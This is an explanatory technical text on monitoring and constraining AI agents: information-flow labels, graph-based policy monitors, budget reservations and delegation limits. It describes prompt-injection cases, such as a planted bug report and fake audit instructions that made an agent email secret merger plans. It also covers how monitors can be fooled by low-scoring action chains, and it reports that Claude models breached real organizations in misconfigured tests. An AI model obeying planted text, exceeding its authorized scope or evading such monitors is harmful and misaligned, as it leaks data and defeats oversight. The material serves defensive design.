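Suppose a user books flights for passengers A and B, with a limit of $100 on B's fare, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. The system replaces B's date and invalidates the flight the agent had chosen for the old date. Everything about A remains approved. If the new flight costs $120, the system asks the user only to raise B's limit. It would refuse outright if the booking broke an airline rule that the user cannot waive.

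Approval of an action doesn't always cover its consequences. If the user pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, the remaining $152 is lost. The system asks the user to approve this loss separately, and asks again if the amount changes.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with three models and a simulated user. Reviewers judged whether each change the agent made was properly authorized. The totals below cover all 492 runs.

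| Guard | Runs with an unsafe change | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 336 |
| AgentSpec, fixed checks on each action | 41 | 353 |
| Progent | 45 | 270 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 8 | 378 |

With Progent, the agent was safer but completed fewer tasks, mostly because of the retail tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its success rate on those tasks was 63%, compared with 88% without a guard. The graph has an advantage in this comparison because developers hand-write its rules for each set of tools, including which values depend on which. Two models did most of the reviewing, and a person settled their disagreements.

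In a separate test, Wang and colleagues changed permissions or facts just before an action and allowed up to four missing items to be supplied. The graph reached the right outcome safely in 91.7% of cases. Discarding all earlier approvals was also safe but succeeded in only 25%, because the agent reached the four-item limit before regaining the approvals it needed. Reusing old approvals without checking them led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. The researchers designed these cases around the changes their graph tracks, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often users revise their instructions this way.

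## Tracking data classes and crossings between environments

So far, the finance assistant's ban on outside email after a confidential read has depended on a single bit, `exposed`. That bit doesn't show whether the assistant read ledger figures or a note about a delivery date, or whether the recipient is an auditor who may see the totals or a supplier who may not. Labels can make these distinctions. A label marks a piece of data with its class or source and stays with anything derived from it.

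### How labels work

Labels for agents usually cover two things. A confidentiality label determines who may receive the data, and an integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, arrange labels in a lattice, an ordering from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Data derived from several inputs takes the join of their labels:

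ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

With two classes, public and confidential, the output is confidential if any input is. Similarly, the output is untrusted if any input is. A confidentiality label can also be the set of people who may read the data, in which case the join is the intersection of the sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a ledger, and Ben, Carla and a supplier may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

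Before each outgoing action, the monitor compares the label with what the recipient is allowed to receive. The table uses the finance assistant as an example, with two confidentiality classes. The context is everything the model has read so far.

| Request | Context before | Context after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a supplier's delivery note | public | public | allow |
| 2. Email the supplier to confirm the date | public | public | allow |
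| 3. Read the ledger | public | confidential | allow |
| 4. Write a summary to report.csv | confidential | confidential | allow; the file becomes confidential |
| 5. Email report.csv to the supplier | confidential | confidential | refuse |
| 6. Email the supplier a new delivery date | confidential | confidential | refuse |

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies the same check to an agent that answers public bug reports. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks its context as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the monitor blocks the post even if the model follows the planted instructions.

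### When everything becomes confidential

Request 6 in the table is harmless, but the monitor refuses it because the model wrote the email with the ledger in its context, and the monitor can't determine which parts of the context influenced the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that one can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

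Labels therefore accumulate. If the summary for Ben and Carla also includes a document that only Ana may read, nobody may read the result. The problem can also outlast the session, because any notes the assistant saves after reading the ledger are confidential, and a later session that opens them becomes confidential too.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured such false alarms with FIDES, the label-tracking agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. In 140 scenarios from the paper's benchmark, none of the tracked data influenced the outgoing action. FIDES flagged 94 of these scenarios, and NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, flagged one. The benchmark and NeuroTaint come from the same paper, so the comparison may favour NeuroTaint.

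### Keeping labels narrow

One remedy is for the company to use separate contexts, with one agent reconciling the ledger and another, which never receives the ledger, writing to suppliers. The second agent has to start from the user's own request, because any instructions written by the first would carry the ledger's label. The drawback is that the agents can't share memory. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tried this approach on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose single memory served its user, the user's manager, a project team and a client. Health details from a private chat could surface when the manager asked about a meeting. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and allowed queries in only four of the twelve possible directions between them.

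Another remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. A tool can mark a supplier's address as public and the balance next to it as confidential. This helps only until the model reads the confidential field. The method in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead keeps a list of the records the agent has read and uses a language model to check whether the outgoing text reveals any of them. Such a check could let the delivery date through and can catch a paraphrase that a pattern search would miss. However, it depends on the model's judgement, which can be wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues make the uncertainty explicit by calculating how likely derived data is to be sensitive.

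The assistant can also handle data by reference. The software stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `v1`. The model can put `v1` into a later call, and the software fills in the contents and checks their label. The context stays public because the model hasn't read the contents. This works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contains. "Copy the ledger to the archive" is such a task, but "pay the overdue invoices" isn't. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that variables reduce over-labelling but slow the agent down.

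Finally, an authorized person or rule can release data. A release should name the data and the recipient, so that approving the monthly totals for the auditor doesn't release the whole ledger to everyone. Microsoft's system can turn each refusal into a request for human approval, but Microsoft acknowledges that these approvals are coarse. They also depend on careful reviewers.

A model can also check a release, as Palumbo and colleagues show with OpenClaw. In their example, a manager asks whether Alex is free this week, and an agent with access to Alex's private messages drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments and a family dinner. A second model finds that the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, so the monitor blocks it. The agent then rewrites the answer from the blocked draft and the explanation of the refusal, without access to the private messages, so it can remove details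 but can't look up new ones. The manager receives only the times. The second model could still miss a cleverly worded reason.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, use different methods to keep planted text from steering an agent. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the plan from the data. A model first writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the system then runs it. An email can supply a value to that program but can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks the origin of each value and checks it before every tool call, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025).

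The same paper warns that features such as exceptions and dynamic types make it hard to prove in advance where information can go, even in restricted Python. A fixed plan is also awkward when the data determines the next step, as with a request to carry out the tasks on a to-do list.

FIDES lets the model choose its next call after each result. It labels messages, calls and results for confidentiality and integrity, and stores a result in a variable if reading it would make the context's label stricter. If the model needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model, which has no tools and must use a fixed output format. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reprints the main model's instructions to open a variable only if the quarantined model's output isn't enough. Opening the variable adds its label to the context.

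FIDES's labels also record the type of an answer, so a policy can release a yes-or-no answer but not free text. Yes-or-no answers still leak information, and twenty of them can identify any whole-dollar balance from $0 to $1,048,575, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A policy that releases such answers should also limit their number.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues found that with policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Without enforcement, the extra steps for hiding data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%, so hiding data helped only when the monitor enforced the labels.

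The guarantee covers data that flows directly into an output, but not everything an observer could infer from which action the agent chose, since some leaks are visible only across runs. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced the agent's choice of action, and NeuroTaint missed three. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* makes the broader criticism that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' description of a separate policy engine that checks labels deterministically.

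Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's data as trusted and public. The finance assistant's ban would not apply to data from an unlabelled ledger tool, so a cautious company should treat unlabelled data as confidential and untrusted.

### Recording who influenced what

A log shows the order of events but not which ones influenced each other. Suppose one agent reconciles the ledger while another answers suppliers:

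1. Agent A reads the ledger.
2. Agent B reads a supplier's question.
3. Agent B emails the supplier.

In a shared log, the email follows a confidential read, so the monitor blocks it even though agent B received nothing from the ledger. If each agent has its own log, the monitor allows the email. But it would also allow the email if agent A had sent agent B the ledger figures before step 3, unless agent A's message carried a label.

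FORGE, a monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph instead. They first presented the work in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. In the graph, each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge from one event to a later one means the first may have influenced the second. A model's message depends on every message in the history the model received, and a tool's result depends on the message that requested it. To evaluate an action, the monitor follows the edges backwards to find everything that may have influenced it.

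FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a query language that can follow chains of any length. In simplified form, a rule against leaks caused by prompt injection looks like this:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event tainted if it depends on a tainted one, and applying it repeatedly carries the taint along the whole chain. The last line blocks an outside message that depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. The finance company would remove `Tainted(a)` from that line, because its ban applies whether or not an attacker is involved.

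In the example, the graph has no path from the ledger to agent B's email, so the monitor allows the email. A message from agent A containing the figures would create a path, and the monitor would block the email. The graph doesn't prevent over-labelling within one agent, though, because each new message depends on the agent's whole history.

FORGE waits until the graph contains everything an action depends on before it decides, because a missing edge can hide a leak. Unnecessary edges can cause needless refusals. FORGE still misses actions that bypass the functions it monitors, such as a program opening its own network connection. Datalog has no built-in operators for time windows, so a rule such as "within the last hour" needs extra work that Dogwood avoids.

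### Tests of the graph monitor

Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on leaks. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing fake compliance-audit instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it sent them in none of the five trials and completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials is a small sample, but the refusals follow from the rules, so the result depends less on the model's behaviour than on whether the rules and graph are correct. FORGE raised the average time per task from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

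A second test used five agents that answer questions about drug safety. The policy required approval before any agent queried a government database. The researchers ran three questions five times each. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in the 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every run.

The largest test of ordinary business rules covered 164 airline and retail tasks, with three models and four trials per task. FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. The overall gain suggests that explaining a refusal can help an agent correct a mistake. The results don't show whether tracking data labels would reduce task success, because the rules concerned matters such as refunds and cancellations.

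AgentDojo gives a better measure of the drawbacks of labels. The researchers used a GPT-4o agent and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a step that itself helps against injection. In the last column, an attack counts as failed if the monitor blocked all its harmful calls.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
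| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool allowlist | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

FIDES's rules block any consequential action once the context contains untrusted text. The test applied them to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which reads that text directly. The 33.2% therefore reflects how much the labels restrict an agent without FIDES's hidden variables, and isn't a score for FIDES itself.

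The provenance rules constrain the arguments of each action. If the context contains untrusted text, the agent may send a message only to a recipient taken from the user's request or another trusted source. For a request such as "delete the largest file", the monitor works out from the file listing which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. If the agent lists the files again after deleting the largest, the next largest takes its place, so the monitor refuses a deletion if any listing it has seen shows a different file as the largest.

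These rules recover much of the lost work, but they mainly protect against injection. If the user asks the assistant to email a supplier, the recipient rule alone wouldn't keep ledger figures out of the email. The remaining successful attacks mostly changed the agent's final answer, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel. FORGE didn't check final answers in this test because they aren't tool calls.

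### Crossings between zones

Some rules concern where an agent acts rather than which data it handles. To enforce them, a company can define zones, such as the office network, a test system and the internet. For each action, the monitor records the source zone, where the agent's code runs, and the target zone, where the action takes effect. If the two differ, the action is an environment crossing.

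Suppose the finance company lets its assistant try out new payment software on a test system. Practice work shouldn't reach real suppliers, so the company adds a rule that a session that has touched a test system may not write to an outside system, meaning any system that isn't on the company's list of test systems. The state is one bit, `touched_test`, which becomes true when the source or target of an allowed action is a test system.

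| Request | Source and target | `touched_test` before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Post a delivery date on a supplier's website | office to internet | false | allow |
| 2. Make a trial payment | office to test | false | allow; the bit becomes true |
| 3. Make a second trial payment | office to test | true | allow |
| 4. Post a delivery date on a supplier's website | office to internet | true | refuse |

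The rule is deliberately broad. After a trial payment, the assistant can't even save a file on the office network. It has to do that work in a new session whose context includes nothing from the old one.

Even a request to read a web page can send data in its address, so the monitor should count a web request as a write unless the address comes from a trusted list. It should determine the zone from the system the connection actually reaches, check again after a redirect, and treat unknown systems as outside.

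Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. The rule against writing from a test session to an outside system would have applied, but to work it would have needed a correct list of test systems, kept separately from the misconfigured settings.

A company can also allow a crossing under certain conditions. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a coding agent works on a local copy of a program and can publish its changes to a shared server. The agent may publish only if every change has a passing security scan that depends on that change in the graph, so it can't satisfy the rule by running the scan first and editing the code afterwards.

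### Simpler rules for whole sessions

Some developers restrict what a session can combine instead of using labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, can access private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate externally. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

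The finance assistant has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, opens ledgers, and sends payments and emails. The company could require approval for outgoing actions, or give the invoices to an agent that can't open the ledgers. Meta also allows a session to change its combination safely. For example, an agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A monitor can enforce this with a few bits of state.

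The rule is easy to apply but addresses only prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent that reads only trusted files can still access ledgers and send email, so it could email a ledger to the wrong person by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Chrome restricts which websites its agent can read and act on. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins (roughly, individual websites) for each session. The agent may read from sites in the first set, and may both read and act on sites in the second. A gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. When ordering groceries, the agent might read a recipe site and fill a basket on a grocer's site, but it couldn't open the user's banking site.

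Within these sets, the design doesn't distinguish one piece of data from another. If a task needs both the bank and the grocer, a hijacked agent could carry account details from one to the other. Chrome adds other safeguards, including a confirmation before the agent visits a banking site. Parker notes that the first version tracks only the sites where the agent may act, so it doesn't yet limit reading separately. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for data theft between sites if a prompt injection succeeded.

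## Enforcing budgets when actions run at the same time

An agent can make several tool calls at once, and several agents can share one budget. A spending rule that works when payments come one after another can then fail, because the monitor has to decide on a new payment before it knows what happened to the earlier ones.

### Three transfers at once

InfoQ recounts an example AWS gave when it released Dogwood. The cap is $5,000, and three requests to transfer $2,000 each arrive before the bank has completed any of them. One version of the rule adds up responses, which are completed transfers, and the other adds up requests, including the one under review.

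| Request | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| 2. Transfer $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| 3. Transfer $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | refuse |

Under the response rule, $6,000 leaves the account. Adding the current request to the total of responses wouldn't help, because each decision would still be based on only $2,000.

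The request rule works only if the monitor records each request before it evaluates the next. If two copies of the monitor evaluated requests 2 and 3 at the same time, each could find only request 1 in the history and allow a transfer that seemed to bring the total to $4,000. Peng and Wu's two credit transfers failed in the same way.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this fault with agents that shared a budget. When the program checked the budget without a lock, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the budget and deduct from it, they overspent in none of 30 runs.

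### Reserving and settling

The general solution is to set money aside before the payment starts:

1. In one indivisible step, the monitor checks that `spent + reserved + amount ≤ 5000` and, if so, adds the amount to `reserved`.
2. The tool makes the payment.
3. The monitor removes the reservation, adds the actual cost to `spent`, and so returns any remainder to the budget.

Every payment that has happened or may still happen is counted in either `spent` or `reserved`. If no payment costs more than its reservation, real spending can't exceed `spent + reserved`, and step 1 keeps that sum within $5,000.

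*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that distinguishes a reservation from a preflight check. The preflight check rejects requests that can't fit in the budget early, but it can't replace the reservation. It doesn't set aside any of the budget, so two requests can both pass even when the budget can't cover both. The runtime saves the reservation and a record of the intended action in a single database transaction before it contacts the outside service. If the computer crashes after sending a payment, the reservation is still there when it restarts.

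The amount has to come from a reliable source. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that takes the price only from the signed checkout, so it rejects a $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim that the price is $1. Its ledger also rejects negative amounts, because otherwise an agent could lower its own total by requesting a payment of −$3,000. *Concordat* (2026), which presents a software library for agents, reports a similar bug in an early version that let an agent increase its allowance by assigning a negative amount to a helper.

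Reservations go to whichever request arrives first, which may not be the most important. In the attack-free runs in *APEX* (2026), a test of payment rules for agents, the budget ran out after ten requests and only half the requests succeeded. If some payments must go through, the company should set aside a separate budget for them.

### Failures and timeouts

Suppose the monitor has reserved $2,000 for a payment.

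| Outcome | Change to `reserved` | Change to `spent` |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays $2,000 | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| The bank pays $1,900 after a discount | −$2,000 | +$1,900 |
| The bank confirms that it made no payment | −$2,000 | none |
| The request times out | none until someone establishes the result | none |

Zhang's runtime returns a reservation in full only if it can confirm that the action never started. If the result remains unknown and no better measurement is available, the runtime charges the maximum. It never treats a timeout, a missing response or a crash as evidence that nothing happened.

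Other systems are stricter. In Khan's library, a failed call forfeits its whole reservation. This makes sense for calls to a language model, because the provider may charge for text the model produced before the error. It makes less sense for payments, where three rejected payments of $1,500 would use up $4,500 of the budget without any money leaving the account. In *TrustBound*, if a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget and someone then withdraws the allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the task may already have spent it. The service cannot automatically reclaim the money later.

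Dogwood's sum of requests also has no settlement step, so an authorized request stays in the total for the rest of the window even if the bank rejects the payment. Subtracting error events would be unsafe, because AWS also records refused requests as errors. A refused payment of $6,000 never entered the total, so subtracting it would create $6,000 of new budget. The request ID would distinguish refused requests from bank rejections, but it isn't among the documented fields that a rule can compare. The rule therefore keeps spending within the cap but may refuse payments that the company could afford.

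### Retries, refusals and refunds

If a payment times out, the harness may send it again. If the monitor treats the retry as a new payment, it counts the amount twice and may refuse the retry, even though the bank may not have paid anything yet. If the monitor instead lets the retry use the existing reservation, the bank might pay twice while the monitor counts only one payment.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries. The bank pays at most once for each key, and the monitor keeps one reservation for it. If the bank doesn't support such keys, the harness should check the outcome of the first attempt before sending another. Zhang's runtime likewise never blindly repeats an action after a crash. Simply blocking repeated payments, as *APEX* did in 20 of 20 attempts, prevents double payment, but the caller making a legitimate retry also needs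 the original result.

Reports of overspending often involve retries. Khan collected 110 GitHub entries about budget problems in agent software, including 63 confirmed incidents, and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group was retry loops, with 27 entries, though a second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with the grouping. Because Khan searched specifically for budget problems, the collection shows that they recur but not how often.

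A refused payment shouldn't count against a spending budget. In the example with three transfers, only $4,000 has gone out, so a later request for $1,000 should succeed. Repeated refusals may still be a warning sign, for example if an agent keeps trying different amounts to find the largest one the monitor will allow. The company can set a separate limit on refusals, such as ten an hour.

Whether a refund should restore the budget depends on the purpose of the cap. If the company wants to limit its net cost, a refund can restore some of the budget. If it wants to limit how much money a faulty agent can move in a day, a refund should restore nothing, or the agent and a dishonest supplier could pass the same $5,000 back and forth all day. Even under a net cap, the monitor should match each refund to its payment and credit it to the day of that payment. Otherwise, a $500 refund for last week's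 order would let the assistant spend $5,500 today.

### Costs unknown in advance

The price of a call to a language model depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and writes. Nobody knows the length of the answer beforehand, so the monitor has to reserve enough of the budget for the longest answer allowed. *Concordat* enforces that maximum by capping each answer at the number of tokens left in the budget.

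The reservation can be much larger than the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. A method that adjusts to earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

A high estimate mainly limits how many calls can run at once. If $10 remains and each call costs $0.50 but reserves $2.50, only four calls can run together, although the budget could pay for twenty. When each call finishes, the unused $2.00 returns to the budget. Once less than $2.50 remains, the monitor will refuse a call even if the budget could cover its actual cost.

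An estimate that is too low is worse, because the total can then exceed the cap. Khan warns about reasoning models, whose providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover. If a call costs more than its reservation, the monitor should record the full cost, even if this takes the total over the cap, and refuse further calls.

Some tools check the cost after each call instead of estimating it beforehand. Khan found that these tools let one call go over the cap before they refused the next. With ten calls running at once, all ten could finish before the first refusal.

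### Fixed and rolling windows

The choice between a calendar-day cap and a cap on any 24-hour period matters most around midnight. If the assistant pays $5,000 at 23:59 on Monday and another $5,000 at 00:01 on Tuesday, the calendar-day cap allows both payments, and $10,000 leaves the company in two minutes. Under the rolling cap, the second payment has to wait until 23:59 on Tuesday. Any fixed window allows spending of up to twice the cap within a period of the same length.

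To save memory under a rolling cap, the monitor can store hourly totals instead of every payment and add up the current hour and the previous 24. These 25 totals cover at least the last 24 hours, so the cap holds, but a payment may count for up to an hour too long. The company could instead keep the calendar-day cap, which matches its accounts, and add a cap of $5,000 in any one hour. That would stop the payment at 00:01 but not one at 01:00.

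A reservation can also last past midnight. If the assistant requests a payment at 23:59 on Monday and the bank confirms it at 00:03, the monitor should keep the amount in `reserved` when the date changes and then add it to Tuesday's `spent`. The payment then counts against both days' budgets, so both caps hold whichever date the bank records.

For a rolling window, the 24 hours should start when the payment settles. If the policy sums request events instead, the 24 hours start when the assistant requests the payment. If the bank then holds a payment requested at 9:00 until noon, the assistant could pay another $5,000 at 9:00 the next day, only 21 hours after the first payment left the account.

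### Budgets for other resources

The same procedure works for anything the monitor can count, as long as the unit reflects the possible harm. The number of calls often reflects it poorly.

| Resource | Sensible unit | What a count of calls would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records read | distinct records returned | one query that returns a whole customer database |
| Messages sent | deliveries, one per recipient | one email to a list of 500 people |
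| Deletions | items destroyed, including everything inside a folder | one call that deletes a folder of 10,000 files |
| Compute | tokens, processor seconds or dollars | one call with a very long answer |
| Disclosure | separate facts about a person, for each recipient | one message that reveals a whole medical history |

The monitor can limit each record query to the number of records left in the budget. It has to expand mailing lists before it reserves budget for a message. For deletions, it should pass the tool a fixed list of files, because a folder may gain files between the check and the deletion.

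Khan measured how poorly counting calls can limit compute. In tests with a cap of about half a cent, limits on the number of steps let one agent spend up to 1,395% of the cap. Zhang's runtime tracks bytes, processor time and peak memory, among other things. These can't all be counted the same way, because a program uses up processor time but releases its memory when it ends.

Time budgets need a reserve for finishing work. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives a run a time limit *W* and reserves part of it, *r*, for winding down. With *W* = 60 minutes and *r* = 10, ordinary work must end by minute 50, leaving ten minutes for tasks such as saving results. The program must calculate the remaining time just before each attempt, because a figure from the start of the run would soon be wrong. A run can still go past the limit. For example, a final check of the work that starts at minute 50 and takes 15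 minutes ends at minute 65. The paper allows this because cutting a check short would leave the work unchecked.

Once an agent has used part of a disclosure budget, that part can't be restored, because a recipient who has learned a fact still knows it the next day. This makes a daily reset unsafe. Twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify a bank balance, so an agent allowed to give five a day could reveal it in four days. A single budget should cover the whole time that the information matters. Repeating a fact to the same recipient needn't count against the budget.

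### Risk budgets

An organisation may also want to limit the chance that its agents break a rule at all. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, the monitor combines the violation probabilities *π*ⱼ that the policies return into one score for step *i*:

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *π*ⱼ)

If two policies each return 10%, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The score at the last step of a task is *v*_T. The organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected total of *v*_T across their tasks within a risk budget *B*. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. When a score is high, the monitor can end the task or ask for human approval, which becomes part of the path and can lower later scores.

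The product in this formula covers the policies at one step, but risk also builds up from step to step. If an agent takes 200 independent actions and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The final score *v*_T doesn't include this build-up unless a policy carries the earlier risk forward in its state. Otherwise, if the last action scores 0.1%, *v*_T is also 0.1%. A monitor could carry the risk forward by storing the probability that no violation has happened yet and multiplying it by 1 − *v*ᵢ for each action it allows. With a limit of 5% for each task, it would allow 51 actions that score 0.1% each.

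The actions are probably not independent, because one mistake can affect many of them. If the agent misreads its instructions at the start, it may break the same rule 200 times. The expected number of violations is 0.2 in every case, but the chance of at least one depends on how the violations are grouped. It is 0.1% if either all 200 actions break a rule or none do, 18% if the actions are independent, and 20% if two violations never occur in the same run. To be safe, a monitor can add the probabilities instead of assuming independence. The sum is never too low if the individual estimates are right, and under the 5% limit it allows 50 actions instead of 51.

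The formula for a single step has the same weakness. If two policies return 10% for the same reason, the true chance of a violation may be 10%, not the 19% the formula gives. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. For example, ten policies at 5% each give a combined score of 40%.

The individual estimates are a bigger problem. One of the paper's sample policies scores an outgoing message by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the top level of the scale. If the agent has read nothing above level 2 on a scale of 4, every outside message scores 50%, but this doesn't mean that half of such messages break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues say their reference system currently treats scores as measures of severity. Turning them into probabilities would take many records of past tasks with the violations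 marked, and not enough of these exist yet.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 independent actions without a single violation, and the result would apply only to future actions that resemble those. A modest error matters a lot over a long task, since a true rate of 0.5% would give a 63% chance of at least one violation in 200 actions. The rate may also change if someone tries to get around the policy. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through actions that each score low. Until a company has tested its estimates, it can use them to choose which actions a person should review, but it shouldn't let a low score override a fixed limit such as the $5,000 cap.

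A risk budget that several agents share also needs reservations. Otherwise, two agents could each use the last 1% of the budget, just as two transfers can each use the last $1,000. In the reference system, updates to the shared record can reach other agents' checks late, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once.

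## Following delegation across agents and sessions

Under the finance company's fourth rule, a helper agent can't have more authority than its parent, or more money than its parent has left. The monitor has to check authority and money differently. If the assistant lets two helpers read invoices, neither can do anything that the assistant couldn't do itself. But if the assistant has $1,000 left and gives each helper a $1,000 budget, together they can spend $2,000. Zhu and Wang (2026) make the same distinction in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, where they explain that copying a permission doesn't widen it but copying a budget creates money that nobody granted.

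### Narrowing rights and dividing budgets

For rights, the invariant compares each helper with its parent:

*R*(helper) ⊆ *R*(parent)

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a scheme in which software outside the agents determines what a helper agent may do. The helper may take only the actions that are allowed both for its parent agent and by its own role. Suppose the parent is an assistant that may read ledgers and email colleagues, and a reporting helper's role allows it to read ledgers and email anyone. The helper may then read ledgers and email only colleagues. The helper is also bound by every ban on a combination of actions that comes from either the parent or the role.

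For money, comparing each helper with its parent isn't enough. Suppose the parent has $3,000 left and starts three helpers. If each inherits the $3,000 limit, no helper has more than the parent, but together they can spend $9,000. If the parent can still make payments too, the exposure is $12,000. The invariant therefore has to cover all of them at once:

parent's balance + helpers' balances + reserved + spent = $3,000

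If each helper receives $1,000 and the parent's balance drops to zero, the total holds. It also holds as money moves between them:

| Event | Parent | A | B | C | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | $3,000 | – | – | – | $0 |
| Parent starts three helpers | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| A pays $600 | $0 | $400 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 |
| B finishes and returns its money | $1,000 | $400 | $0 | $1,000 | $600 |
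| Parent gives A another $500 | $500 | $900 | $0 | $1,000 | $600 |

Before the last two steps, A couldn't have paid an $800 invoice, although B had $1,000 that it didn't need. The helpers could instead reserve money from one shared budget, which leaves nothing idle, but they would have to contact that budget for every payment. Zhu and Wang show why this fails when the network splits. If two disconnected helpers each have a record of $1,000 in the shared budget, neither can check whether the other has spent it, so they may spend $2,000 unless one of them waits. If both need to keep working, someone has to divide the money before the connection fails.

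Taking back an agent's payment allowance is riskier than granting it. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance. B then uses that allowance and A's payment also completes, so three payments are made on a budget for two. Their protocol returns an allowance only with proof that the payment hasn't happened and can't happen later.

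A budget can also grow when two branches of the work meet. If two agents pass the same $1,000 budget to a third, the third must not count it as $2,000. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore combines budgets only if they have no money in common.

### Tokens that carry delegated rights

A helper may call services that know nothing about its parent, so it needs proof of its rights. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a signed token that gains a new block at each delegation. The block names the delegator and the recipient, lists the recipient's rights and gives a reason for the delegation. It can't extend the token's expiry time. In one of Prakash's examples, the rights narrow twice:

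| Signed by | Recipient | Tools | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| the root authority | orchestrator | all | $5.00 |
| orchestrator | research analyst | search, browse | $0.50 |
| research analyst | temporary helper | search | $0.10 |

A service that receives the token checks every signature and rejects the token if any block grants more than the one before it. The helper can't edit an earlier block without invalidating that block's signature. In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond.

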